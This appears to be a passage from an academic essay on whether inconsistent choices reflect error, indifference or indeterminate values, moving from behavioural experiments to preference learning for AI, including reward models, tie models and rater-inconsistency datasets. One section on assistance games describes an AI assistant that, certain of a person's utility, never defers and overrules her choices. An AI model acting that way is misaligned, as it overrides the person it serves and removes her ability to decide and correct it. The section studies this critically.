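Besides error, Adeney's category includes random-utility models, in which a person draws from a set of utility functions each time she chooses. Suppose 70% of the woman's draws favour H over A. A function that ranks H above A also ranks H above any mixture of the two, so she will also choose H over her mixture 70% of the time. She therefore passes the test for stochastic choice even if she is drawing from her admissible functions and her values don't settle the choice between H and A.

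The size of the second weight could help separate such a person from one who has a fixed preference and makes errors. If the first weight on H is 70%, the mixture is much closer in value to H than A is, so errors should influence the second choice more. In a logit model with the same slope for both choices, the person with the fixed preference would give H a weight of only about 56% in the second stage, while someone who draws among utility functions would give it 70% again.

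Adeney checked whether second-stage weights moved towards 50% in this way. Among the answers that fitted stochastic choice, 36% to 45% did, depending on the version of the task, compared with the 37% to 39% expected if second-stage answers were random. So there is little sign of the pattern expected from a fixed preference with errors of constant size, though errors that vary in size between questions might not produce it.

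The test for preference uncertainty relies entirely on whether people opt out. In the slider version, people who had opted out of a first-stage question opted out of the related second-stage question 24% of the time, compared with 6% for everyone else. Someone who can't compare two lotteries should also have trouble comparing one of them with a mixture of both, so Adeney sees this as weak support for preference uncertainty. But opting out meant accepting an unknown lottery, and most people prefer to give an answer, so Adeney treats the opt-out rate as a likely lower bound on uncertainty.

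Adeney advises giving people the option they choose most often. Like the minimal-swaps rule, this advice suits someone who has a preference and makes errors, but not someone who draws among her admissible functions.

Some mixing may have nothing to do with preferences between the options. Adeney describes a 2024 experiment in which Rehbeck and Stelnicki let people mix a larger and a smaller amount of money. Anyone who likes money should put all the weight on the larger amount, since there is no conflict of values to resolve and nothing to hedge. Yet more than 70% of the mixtures gave the smaller amount some chance. Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects never switched when one option dominated the other and they answered three times in a row, so the difference may come from the format. People who can spread weight between two options may do so out of habit, or because they don't understand that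 it costs them money. A mixture of H and A made in the same way would be weak evidence that the woman's values leave the choice open.

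## Do second thoughts, confidence and response times reveal errors?

Suppose the interviewer shows the woman her ten answers, five for the job near her family (H) and five for the job abroad (A), and asks if she wants to change any. She might say that she had the exchange rate wrong on two of the days and would now choose H. This suggests a test: she should withdraw an answer that was an error once she sees it clearly, but she can stand by both answers if her values don't settle the choice.

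The statistician Leonard Savage applied this test to himself. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between hypothetical gambles, and Savage's answers violated a principle of his own theory. After thinking it over, he changed his answers, and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error".

### Letting people revise

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied this kind of second thought in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules that decision theorists expect rational choices to follow, and asked whether they wanted each rule to make a choice for them or would rather choose themselves. The participants then answered 33 questions about gambles, which the experimenters picked because people tend to break the rules on them. Finally, they saw each rule they had adopted next to the answers that broke it. They could change the answers, drop the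 rule, do both or do nothing, and any of these decisions could determine their pay.

Between 82% and 90% of people adopted each rule, but those who adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. Consistency requires someone who picks one gamble over another to do so every time. Dominance requires picking the gamble with the better chance of exceeding any given amount. The next table shows what people did when their choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted.

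| Rule | Conflicts | Changed answers to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed both the rule and their answers, or changed their answers in a way that still broke the rule.

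The woman's ten answers break the rule of consistency. Nobody in the experiment dropped this rule after seeing that they had answered the same question in two ways. This seems to favour error as the explanation, but revising the answers doesn't show that a person had a preference to begin with, because she can make them agree by changing either one. If the woman's values leave H and A unranked, she loses nothing by answering "home" every time, and she may like to be consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding the rule and her choices. Their definition of a mistake is broader than choice error, which requires her to have had a preference when she answered. They also acknowledge that their experiment can't identify indifference.

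The results for dominance count against the other half of the test. Anyone who wants more money has a reason to follow this rule, and 90% of people adopted it, more than adopted any other rule. Yet after seeing where their choices conflicted with it, they left about half of the conflicts unresolved. Their values presumably settled which gamble was better, so people can stand by an answer after reflection even when it is an error.

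Some of these people may not have understood why their answers broke the rule, and others were probably tired. People left 31% of conflicts in place the first time they reviewed a given rule and 40% the last time, a difference that could be chance. In a version where it cost $1 to choose for oneself, people adopted more rules and had more conflicts to review, and the share they left in place rose from 33% at the first review to 65% at the last.

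### Does revision uncover a ranking or create one?

People may also change their answers because they feel they ought to agree with a rule an experimenter shows them. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included an unappealing opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, requires people to choose in a cycle. Only about 10% of people adopted each opposite. When these people's answers conflicted with an opposite they had adopted, they changed the answers to fit it 20% of the time and dropped the opposite 35% of the time. So pressure to conform doesn't explain most of the revisions in the laboratory, though it may explain some.

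Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, with 500 participants, provides weaker evidence. It focused on independence, the principle that a preference between two gambles shouldn't change when both are combined in the same way with a third. People changed their answers to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite equally often. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the similarity partly to noisier choices online. Whatever the cause, the 31% for independence can't be read as the share of answers that people recognised as errors.

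One participant, who had switched every choice that broke the rule to follow it, wrote that those choices had been "the ones that troubled me most". Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people use axioms to help them make difficult decisions. The woman could do the same with a rule such as "family first". She would then have a ranking and might be glad of it, but that would not show that her earlier answers of "abroad" had gone against her preference.

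In an older experiment, people were less willing to revise their choices. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, which consists of two choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. In each choice, some outcomes are the same whichever gamble the person takes, and the two choices differ only in what those shared outcomes pay. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, shared outcomes shouldn't matter, so a person should take the safer gamble both times or the riskier one both times. Slovic and Tversky showed people an argument against their choices and let them choose again. Few changed their minds, and the most common pattern still violated the principle.

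Those choices were hypothetical and the sample was small, but a later replication with 147 people and real payments had a similar result. The share of people who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after they read the arguments, but many individuals switched. Of the 60 who broke it at first, 32 switched after reading an argument for following it. Of the 87 who followed it at first, 33 switched after reading Allais's argument for breaking it.

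Both groups may have made errors, and each argument may have helped people find their own preference. But the arguments may also have given people a new view, and some would probably have switched without reading anything. To find out, researchers could also show the opposing argument to the people who switched. They should resist it if they had discovered a settled preference, but might switch back if their values leave the matter open.

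In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) ask whether people who break such axioms are making mistakes or expressing their true preferences. Value indeterminacy is a third possibility. A person who stands by two conflicting answers may reject the axiom that those answers break, or she may accept it but lack a preference for it to apply to.

### Which kidney decisions do people change?

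In the larger of their two kidney studies, Boerstler and colleagues followed each choice with a window that named the patient about to receive the kidney and asked the participant to continue or go back. Participants went back less than 2% of the time, even on the controversial pairs, where their answer on a given day differed from their usual one far more often than that. Wrong clicks therefore can't explain most of those departures, unless participants clicked through the window without reading it.

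The number of features that differed between the two patients didn't explain why people changed their answers. The patients differed on all five features in each controversial pair, but they also did in one of the easy pairs, where people almost always gave their usual answer. Haste didn't explain the changes either. On each controversial pair, participants took a median of 8 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds when they didn't.

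The best predictor of how stable an answer was is how close the two patients were in priority. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list, then used those weights to score both patients. Answers to controversial pairs were more stable when the scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43.

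They interpret a small gap as a difficult decision, but they inferred the difficulty from choices and report no ratings of difficulty or confidence. The calculation is also partly circular, because when a participant splits her answers on a pair, those answers pull the pair's estimated scores together. Each repeated pair supplied at most 20 of a participant's 600 answers, though, so this probably explains only part of the correlation. The scores also put every patient on a single scale, so two patients whom a participant can't rank will tend to get similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that people who change their answers on such pairs may be indifferent and following a stable strategy. People with incomplete preferences could also be following a stable strategy.

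Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people's general approach changed between sessions by training a separate model on each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time on average. Models of a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule agreed 89% of the time, so about half of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session. The researchers take the rest as evidence that people changed how they decided, but the simulated person never made a mistake, so ordinary errors could also explain some of it.

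### What response times add

People take longer to compare things that are closer in value, even when they are only judging which of two numbers is larger. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) use this regularity to infer preferences from noisy choices. They start from a random-utility model in which a person prefers the option with the higher average utility.

Choice frequencies alone can't show which option a person values more on average unless the analyst makes assumptions about the noise. Suppose a woman is choosing between a job near home (H) and a job abroad (A). On 60 days out of 100, H seems better to her by 1 unit, and on the other 40, A seems better by 3. She picks H 60% of the time, but A is better on average by 0.6. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise, as logit and probit do, would wrongly conclude that she values H more.

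Response times would reveal the problem, because her answers of "abroad" would be quick and her answers of "home" slow. If she picks H with probability p, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that she prefers H, or is at worst indifferent, whenever

(1 − p) × F_A(t) ≤ p × F_H(t) for every time t,

where F_H(t) is the share of her "home" answers that she gives within t seconds, and F_A(t) is the same for "abroad". If the inequality is strict at some t, her preference for H is strict. In other words, "home" must be at least as common as "abroad" among the answers she gives within any time limit. The next table shows two invented records of 100 answers each.

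| Time limit | First record: home / abroad | Second record: home / abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20 / 5 | 10 / 25 |
| 10 seconds | 40 / 15 | 30 / 35 |
| 20 seconds | 55 / 30 | 50 / 39 |
| None | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |

In the first record, "home" is ahead at every time limit, so the woman prefers H. In the second, "abroad" is ahead among the quick answers, so the condition fails and her preference remains unknown unless the analyst assumes something about the noise.

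The proof assumes that larger utility gaps produce faster answers, so an answer within t seconds implies a gap of at least a certain size. The analyst doesn't need to know exactly how gaps translate into seconds. If the condition holds, gaps above any given size favour H at least as often as they favour A, so the average gap can't favour A. The condition always holds for the preferred option if the data come from a logit or probit model in which larger gaps produce faster answers. It also holds for the drift-diffusion models common in psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it is strong enough to decide.

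With symmetric noise, response times can reveal a preference between two jobs the woman has never compared. Suppose she picks H over the compromise job, M, 80% of the time. The utility gap between H and M is then negative 20% of the time and, by symmetry, more than twice its average another 20% of the time. Those larger gaps produce the fastest quarter of her choices of H, so the 25th percentile of her response times for H corresponds to a gap of exactly twice the average. In general, if she picks H with probability p, the percentile is (1 − p)/p.

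Suppose this percentile is 6 seconds. She also picks H over C, the job two hours away, 75% of the time, and the relevant percentile for that pair is the 33rd, which is 4 seconds. The shorter time means that the average gap between H and C must be larger than the gap between H and M, so she prefers M to C. Her choice frequencies alone might suggest the opposite, since she picks H more often against M than against C. The inference assumes that gaps affect response times in the same way for both pairs, which might not be true if one job takes longer to read about.

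The slow departures in the kidney study seem to fit what the theorem predicts for errors. However, the theorem applies to one person's answers, and the study's medians combine many people. People who waver may just be slower in general, and Boerstler and colleagues found a weak correlation between wavering and slower responses.

### Torn or nearly equal?

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' model assumes that every answer reflects some utility gap. If the woman's values are indeterminate, what an analyst using the model concludes about her depends on how she chooses. Suppose she draws one of her two admissible utility functions at random each time. In the earlier table, H beats A by 5 on one function and loses by 5 on the other, so she will pick each job equally often and equally fast, and the analyst will conclude that she is indifferent.

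Now the employer abroad offers the small raise. H scores 4 more than the improved job, A+, on one function and 7 less on the other. She still picks each job half the time, so her choice frequencies don't reflect the raise. But she is now quicker to say "abroad", so by the theorem she strictly prefers A+. The preference inferred from her response times, however, is an average of her two functions, which still rank the two jobs in opposite orders.

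She may instead keep both functions in mind and feel torn, which will probably make her slow. Someone who finds the jobs almost equal will probably be slow too, because, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out, people take longer to discover that they are indifferent than to recognise a clear preference. The slightly slower "I don't know" answers in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment fit either explanation. The stakes might help to distinguish the two, since people may soon give up comparing two similar mugs but agonise for weeks over where to live. Even so, a woman who always settles hard choices in favour of her family could answer at once.

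Researchers can also control how long people have to decide. In *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021) study a model in which each option has a true value that the person doesn't know at first. In one of their examples, people choose between QR codes that pay according to the number of black squares, and someone with only a few seconds has to guess from a small sample. For the two jobs, the model is the logit formula with a slope that gets steeper as the woman has more time, plus any initial bias towards one job. If H is better by 1 and there is no bias, she picks it 62% of the time when the slope is 0.5, 73% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 4. If the jobs are equally good, more time doesn't change how often she picks each one.

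So if her answers still vary after she has had as long as she wants, lack of time is unlikely to be the reason. Slower answers were less stable in the kidney results, but that doesn't conflict with this, because participants chose how long to take and spent longer on the harder pairs. But if her answers keep varying, it could mean either that the jobs are equal or that her values are indeterminate.

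### What does a low-confidence answer mean?

The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber ask people how much a gamble is worth to them, then how certain they are, from 0% to 100%, that its true worth to them lies within a narrow range around that figure. Enke and Graeber call the shortfall from 100% cognitive uncertainty. People with more of it tend to respond less to differences in the odds, as if they fell back on a middling answer when they had trouble working out what a gamble was worth.

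The question assumes that the gamble has a true worth to her, and a similar question about the two jobs would assume that one of them is better. If the woman says she is 55% sure that "home" is the better choice, she may believe that one job is better but doubt that she has identified it. She may think the jobs hardly differ. Or she may think that neither job is better, and have chosen a number near 50% because the scale didn't let her say so.

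The interviewer could avoid this by asking separately how certain she is that H is better, that A is better, and that neither is. Answers of 10%, 10% and 80% would clearly show that she thinks it likely that neither job is better, rather than that she is unsure which one is. She could still mean either that the jobs are equal or that she can't rank them, and she could be wrong about her own values.

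### Comparing the predictions

The next table lists what we would expect under each explanation. It separates errors into slips and misjudgements because they feel different to the person making them. These expectations are tendencies, and none follows strictly from the definitions.

| Explanation | When she sees the answer again | Confidence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Withdraws it at once | High, since she thinks she gave the other answer | Often fast |
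| Misjudgement | Withdraws it if she finds the fault in her reasoning | Low if the comparison felt hard, high if she missed the problem | Slow if the jobs are close, fast if she was careless |
| Near-indifference | Keeps it or changes it without regret | Low about which job is better | Slow, or fast if she doesn't much care |
| Value indeterminacy | Keeps it, or adopts a ranking to be consistent | Low about which job is better | Slow, or fast if she has a habit for settling such choices |

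Apart from slips, all of these can produce a slow, unsure answer that she changes when someone questions it. The clearest evidence of error is a specific fault she can point to, such as using the wrong exchange rate, especially if correcting it always moves her answer in the same direction.

Near-indifference and value indeterminacy match in every column. To tell them apart, the interviewer could combine the small-improvement test with a question about confidence. If the woman was nearly indifferent between the jobs, a $5,000 raise for H, the job near home, should quickly make her confident that H is better. If she is as unsure as before, her values may be indeterminate, or one job may be better and the comparison too hard for her to work out.

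## How do preference-learning systems treat undecided people?

Second thoughts, confidence ratings and response times can help an interviewer who has days to study one woman's choice between two jobs. Developers who train AI systems on human judgments usually have much less information. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person picks the better of two answers that a language model has written to the same prompt. The developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to many such picks, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that in widely used datasets the same person rarely judges the same answer twice, so developers can't tell whether that person's judgments vary.

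### Fitting scores to forced answers

Reward models often use the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the logit formula with a slope of 1 and the model's scores, here r(H) and r(A), in place of fixed utilities. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. Let P be the probability of "home" that the current scores imply. Each answer of "home" raises r(H) and lowers r(A) by an amount proportional to 1 − P, so a surprising answer changes the scores more than an expected one. If the woman says "home" seven times out of ten, the changes cancel out when P is 0.7 and the scores differ by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If she says it five times out of ten, they cancel out when the scores are equal.

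The scores come out equal whether she is torn between the jobs, finds them exactly equal or clicks at random, as in any logit model. If she clicks at random on every question, all her scores will bunch together, which has the same effect as a low slope. Some versions estimate a slope for each person. A woman torn about many pairs would then get a low slope, as a careless one would, and her answers would have less influence on the scores.

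Fitting several pairs at once can turn indecision into a ranking with errors. In example (c), the woman always takes the job abroad with a small raise (A+) over the same job without it, but splits her choices evenly between H and either version. The next table shows the best fit to this pattern with three Bradley-Terry scores, given equal numbers of answers about each pair.

| Choice | Her answers | Fitted model |
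|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 100% | 82% |
| A+ over H | 50% | 68% |
| H over A | 50% | 68% |

The fitted scores describe someone who ranks A+ first, H second and A last, and who turns down a free raise 18% of the time. The real woman has no such ranking and always takes the raise. Developers could notice the mismatch by comparing the two columns, but only if they had asked her about each pair several times.

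### How forced answers make a rational person look noisy

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will appear to be "bounded-rational", meaning rational only within the limits of her abilities. Their argument starts from two conditions that complete preferences satisfy:

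- Asymmetry: if she prefers x to y, she doesn't prefer y to x.
- Negative transitivity: if she prefers x to y, then for any third option z, she prefers x to z or z to y.

If a learner treats every forced answer as a preference, the woman appears to break the first condition as soon as she says "home" on Monday and "abroad" on Thursday. Her actual preferences break only the second condition. Because she prefers A+ to A, that condition requires her to prefer A+ to H or H to A, and she has neither preference. A learner that assumes her preferences are complete can explain her reversals only as mistakes.

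Benavoli and colleagues distinguish a person with conflicting utility functions from one with limited discernment, who has a single utility function but can't detect small differences in it. A forced answer of "abroad" is an error if she can't tell that H is slightly better, but neither answer is an error if she has two utility functions that disagree. The probit model treats both cases as noise around a single utility function.

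The misreading matters most when the learner has to decide whose judgment to rely on. In an assistance game, an AI assistant tries to maximise a person's utility, which it has to learn from her choices. It can carry out its plan, do nothing, or defer to her and let her approve or block the plan. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the assistant never does worse by deferring if she is fully rational, but that deferring is never the best option if she makes errors and the assistant is certain of her utility. In 1,000 simulations where the assistant learned from 30 noisy preferences, they also found that an assistant whose estimates included no measure of uncertainty never deferred.

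Suppose an assistant is certain that the job near home (H) is worth 1 unit more to the woman than the job abroad (A), and expects her to choose H 73% of the time. Letting her choose would give her 0.27 units less on average than accepting H, so the assistant accepts H for her. But if she sometimes chooses A because one of her admissible utility functions favours it, those choices aren't mistakes, and the assistant has overruled her for no good reason.

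The argument needs her to vary her answers, so it doesn't apply if she settles every hard choice in favour of her family.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people return both options when neither is better. They illustrate this with a simulated person who has two hidden utility functions and returns both options whenever the functions disagree. From 100 of these choices, their method recovered both functions, apart from changes of scale that leave the rankings the same. However, the method already assumed two functions and the correct rule for combining them, and the simulated person made no errors. A real person might also return both options because she can't tell which is slightly better.

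### Earlier models with a third answer

In *Indecision modeling* (2021), Duncan McElfresh and colleagues had already added a third answer to models of this kind. Their study of kidney allocation let participants say they couldn't decide, and according to Flanigan and Si, participants used this option frequently. McElfresh and colleagues proposed several explanations for when people would do so. In some, indecision depends on how far apart the two patients' utilities are, and in others on how desirable each choice is.

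A model in which indecision depends on desirability can distinguish two cases that the tie models of Rao and Kupper and of Davidson can't. Two options can be close in utility because both are very attractive or because neither is, and a person might hesitate for different reasons in each case. But each option still has a single utility, so a job that is excellent for a person's family and poor for their career could get the same number as one that is mediocre for both.

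In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), Jinsong Liu, Dongdong Ge and Ruihao Zhu applied the tie models to training language models. According to Flanigan and Si, the paper found that ignoring ties has a downside. A reward model that allows ties no longer has to learn from an arbitrary pick, which is an improvement, but it has the same limitation as the original tie models. If a person calls two answers tied because one is kind and the other is honest, the model will give both answers similar scores.

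### Keeping the evidence for each side separate

Flanigan and Si avoid this by recording the evidence for each option separately. They assume that a person has several priorities, each with a weight. For a choice between x and y, s⁺ is the weighted evidence from the priorities that favour x, and s⁻ is the weighted evidence from those that favour y. The model then uses two quantities:

- the valence, r = s⁺ + s⁻, which measures how much is at stake in total, and
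- the decisiveness, κ = s⁺ − s⁻, which measures how far the evidence favours x.

Two thresholds determine the person's state. If r is below τ_r, she is indifferent. If r is at least τ_r but κ lies between −τ_κ r and τ_κ r, she is in conflict. Otherwise she prefers the option with more evidence.

Suppose the woman weights family and pay at ½ each, and the jobs have the scores in the earlier table. C is the job two hours from her family. Let τ_r be 0.25 points and τ_κ be one-third, so one side must have at least twice as much evidence as the other before she prefers it.

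| Comparison | Evidence for the first job | Evidence for the second job | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| H or C | 1 | 0 | Prefers H |
| A+ or A | 0.5 | 0 | Prefers A+ |
| H or A | 2.5 | 2.5 | Conflict |
| H or A+ | 2.5 | 3 | Conflict |

These results match those from the two admissible functions, one counting family double and the other counting pay double. They match because requiring twice as much evidence on one side is the same as requiring agreement among all functions whose weights on family and pay differ by a factor of up to two. The conflict state is therefore a form of incomplete preference, and it passes the small-improvement test.

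The indifference state does not require the options to be exactly equal. If the raise were worth only 0.2 points of pay, the total evidence would be 0.1, and the model would class the woman as indifferent between the job with the raise and the job without it, though the first is plainly better. The model also has no state for someone who has strong reasons on both sides and judges that they balance exactly. With τ_κ above zero, it would class that person as being in conflict.

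### When the two tallies reduce to one score

Flanigan and Si prove that standard models such as Bradley-Terry are special cases of their own. The first requirement is that both thresholds are zero, which removes the indecisive states and makes the probability of each answer depend only on κ, the difference between the tallies. A pair with 2.5 points on each side and a pair with none on either both have a κ of zero, so people choose each option half the time in both cases.

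The second requirement concerns rules that cover many cases, such as a policy for allocating kidneys. Each priority must be separable, meaning that its evaluation of one case doesn't depend on what the rule does in the others. When both requirements hold, an option's score is the weighted sum of the values each priority assigns it, and the difference between two scores equals κ. Conversely, any set of scores can be rewritten as a model with one separable priority and zero thresholds.

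Fairness often fails the second requirement. In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, a rule has to assign two goods, each to one of two people, and the respondent mainly wants each person to get one. If she is asked who should get the first good, her answer depends on who gets the second, which the question leaves out. Across the possibilities, fairness favours each recipient equally, so it doesn't affect her answer. If she also cares slightly about her family, and one of the two people is a relative, her answers will reflect only that concern. A learner that assumes separable priorities will then recommend giving both goods to the relative.

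Less extreme cases can produce answers that no set of scores fits, including cycles. The person would look inconsistent even though her priorities were clear, because the questions left out something she needed to know.

### What forced answers cost in simulations

To measure the damage from forced answers, Flanigan and Si simulated a learner that asks questions about how to choose among five candidates, each with five features. They drew 40 sets of true weights at random and gave both thresholds a value of 0.25. The learner assumed the Bradley-Terry model. When a simulated person had a preference, she answered as the model predicts. When she was in conflict or indifferent, she followed one of three other rules:

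- flip a coin,
- go by the most heavily weighted feature that gives a clear answer, which is a lexicographic rule, or
- choose the candidate most like herself.

The learner's estimates of the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The next table shows how much utility was lost when the learner used these estimates to choose candidates. The average loss is a share of the typical utility gap between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case loss is the largest possible loss, as a share of the largest possible gap.

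| Rule when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

Favouring candidates like oneself did the most harm because it pulled the estimated weights towards the person's own features, which may have nothing to do with her priorities. The lexicographic rule exaggerated the weight of the top feature by 0.13 on average, which did less harm because she cares about that feature. Coin flips don't push the weights in any particular direction, so the average loss was small. But the remaining errors could be in any direction, including towards features she hardly values, so the worst case was worse than under the lexicographic rule.

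The low average losses are reassuring for a system that makes many small decisions, but less so for one that allocates kidneys. The losses may also depend on how Flanigan and Si simulated people. They drew the weights from a distribution that usually puts most of the weight on one or two features, and someone who cares about many things should be in conflict more often.

The measure of loss also leaves out part of the problem, because it compares candidates by the weighted sum of their features and so counts a loss even when the simulated person was in conflict and couldn't have called either candidate better. In the job example, A+ has a weighted sum half a point higher than H's, so recommending H counts as a half-point loss. Flanigan and Si don't claim that the weighted sum is what a person most prefers. Their figures show how badly forced answers distort estimates of the weights, but not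 how much worse off an undecided person would be.

### Learning from "I can't decide"

Reports of indecision also contain information about a person's weights. Suppose the learner knows the woman's thresholds and each job's scores, but not w, the weight she gives to family (the rest goes to pay). If she has to choose and says "home", w is above ½. If she can also answer "I can't decide", then "home" means that w is at least ⅔, and "I can't decide" means that it is between ⅓ and ⅔. Without noise, a forced answer rules out half of the possible weights, while each of the three answers available when she can report indecision rules out two-thirds.

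In further simulations, Flanigan and Si compared learners that chose their own questions and found large gains from using reports of indecision. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports brought its error in the weights below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions its error was 0.014. A learner that received only forced answers still had an error of 0.16, even though those answers followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The gains were almost as large when the learner also had to estimate the thresholds.

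Discarding the questions people couldn't answer worked worst. A learner that did this had an error of 0.34 after the same 100 questions, and 0.62 with thresholds of 0.6. It did badly partly because it had fewer answers to learn from, and partly because those answers were a biased sample that came only from pairs where the person found the choice clear. Forced answers did better than reports of indecision only at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about most questions. Even there, the forced answers had the unrealistic advantage of following the Bradley-Terry model whenever the person was undecided.

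Letting people say whether they were conflicted or indifferent helped the learner almost no more than a single "can't decide" answer. This makes sense because the learner was trying to find the weights, and either report can narrow them down. An adviser also needs to know which one applies, because it can pick a job for the woman if she doesn't care which she gets, but if she is torn, picking for her settles something that matters a great deal to her. Flanigan and Si likewise suggest keeping the distinction, because indifference shows where a rule can be flexible and conflict shows where it involves a hard moral trade-off.

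The simulations assume that people report their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say they are undecided too often, to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the benefits may be smaller when the learner can't choose its questions. People may also report indecision for reasons unrelated to balanced priorities. About half of Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects did so when algebra hid the payments of two gambles. A learner of this kind would infer from those reports that the evidence for the two gambles was nearly balanced or too weak to matter.

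Some evidence suggests that people feel torn in such tasks. Flanigan and Si reanalysed 20 interviews about kidney allocation, each with three choices between patients, and looked for signs of indecision such as hedging, going back and forth, or saying that the choice was difficult. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and signs on two or more choices in eight. One participant had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had one dependent, and a patient who would live 20 more years and had none. The participant said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". That sounds like conflict, but we would also expect hedging and self-correction from someone who is still working out a clear preference.

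### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether people who rate AI output have preferences about it in the first place. They sort responses into four categories:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds only because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever stands out.
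- A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the process, such as not reading the text.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, even if it isn't fully formed.

If someone picks one answer 75% of the time, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference. But a random-utility model would treat the same choices this way even if the person had no preference, or if their picks depended on the order of the answers.

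Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets to measure how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. The researchers paired similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart on a scale of about 100. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

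The PRISM figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often people change their minds. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompt or, far more often, the chatbot's response was different, so different scores may have been reasonable. In a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the inconsistency rate was about 55%, and it was nearly the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones. If differences between prompts were the main cause, the rate should have fallen as the prompts became more alike. Something else must explain most of the variation, and the different responses are an obvious candidate.

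Of the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and chatbot were all the same, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers count as a non-attitude. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers count this as a constructed preference because a reader could see the reply as either balanced or evasive.

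### Do the categories separate indeterminacy from error?

Artifacts correspond roughly to choice errors, and value indeterminacy would fall mostly under constructed preferences. Someone who values both balance and frankness might have one admissible function that rates the neutral reply highly and another that doesn't. But the same two scores could come from someone who firmly dislikes evasive replies and didn't notice the evasion the first time.

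Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the categories mainly by content, asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. The scores had little influence, and the average gap was 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. They classed as non-attitudes all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, seven of the eight factual cases, and none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They treat this pattern as support for their categories, but they had used the content to assign them. They also concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may produce identical behaviour.

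Two of their examples show how hard it is to separate errors from missing preferences. One person scored an accurate, helpful answer about geocaching at 89 and 15, which they call a non-attitude. Another scored a useless reply, which only repeated the prompt, at 47 and 1, which they call an artifact. In both cases the quality of the reply was clear and one score didn't fit it. If the 47 came from careless reading, the 15 could have too. Even when the prompt and response match, the rest of the conversation may differ, which can change how helpful the reply is.

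The PluriHarms data offer a better test, because about 100 people scored the same seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs to be equivalent apart from their wording, and on these 16.7% of the scores were more than 30 points apart. They interpret such gaps as constructed preferences. The average scores suggest that the cause differed between pairs:

| Topic of the pair | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
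|---|---|---|
| Executives at Goldman Sachs | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Nuclear reactor controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Random slips should cancel out across many people, so they are unlikely to explain the 15-point difference between the two reactor prompts. People were probably responding to the wording, or they saw a real difference between the requests that the researchers didn't. On the security pair, individuals often scored the two prompts very differently, but the averages were nearly equal. That pattern could come from random slips, or from people whose values leave the question open and who see it differently each time.

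In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, and 7.9% of the scores reversed the intended order by more than 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these reversals as non-attitudes, though they acknowledge that a reversal might instead reflect unusual values, and that a single researcher decided which prompt in each pair was worse. Someone who cares a great deal about cruelty to animals could also move a slider the wrong way by mistake.

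### Removing inconsistent people

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and show that removing inconsistent people can change the results. In PluriHarms, people with below-average inconsistency gave harm scores 13 points higher than everyone else's. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

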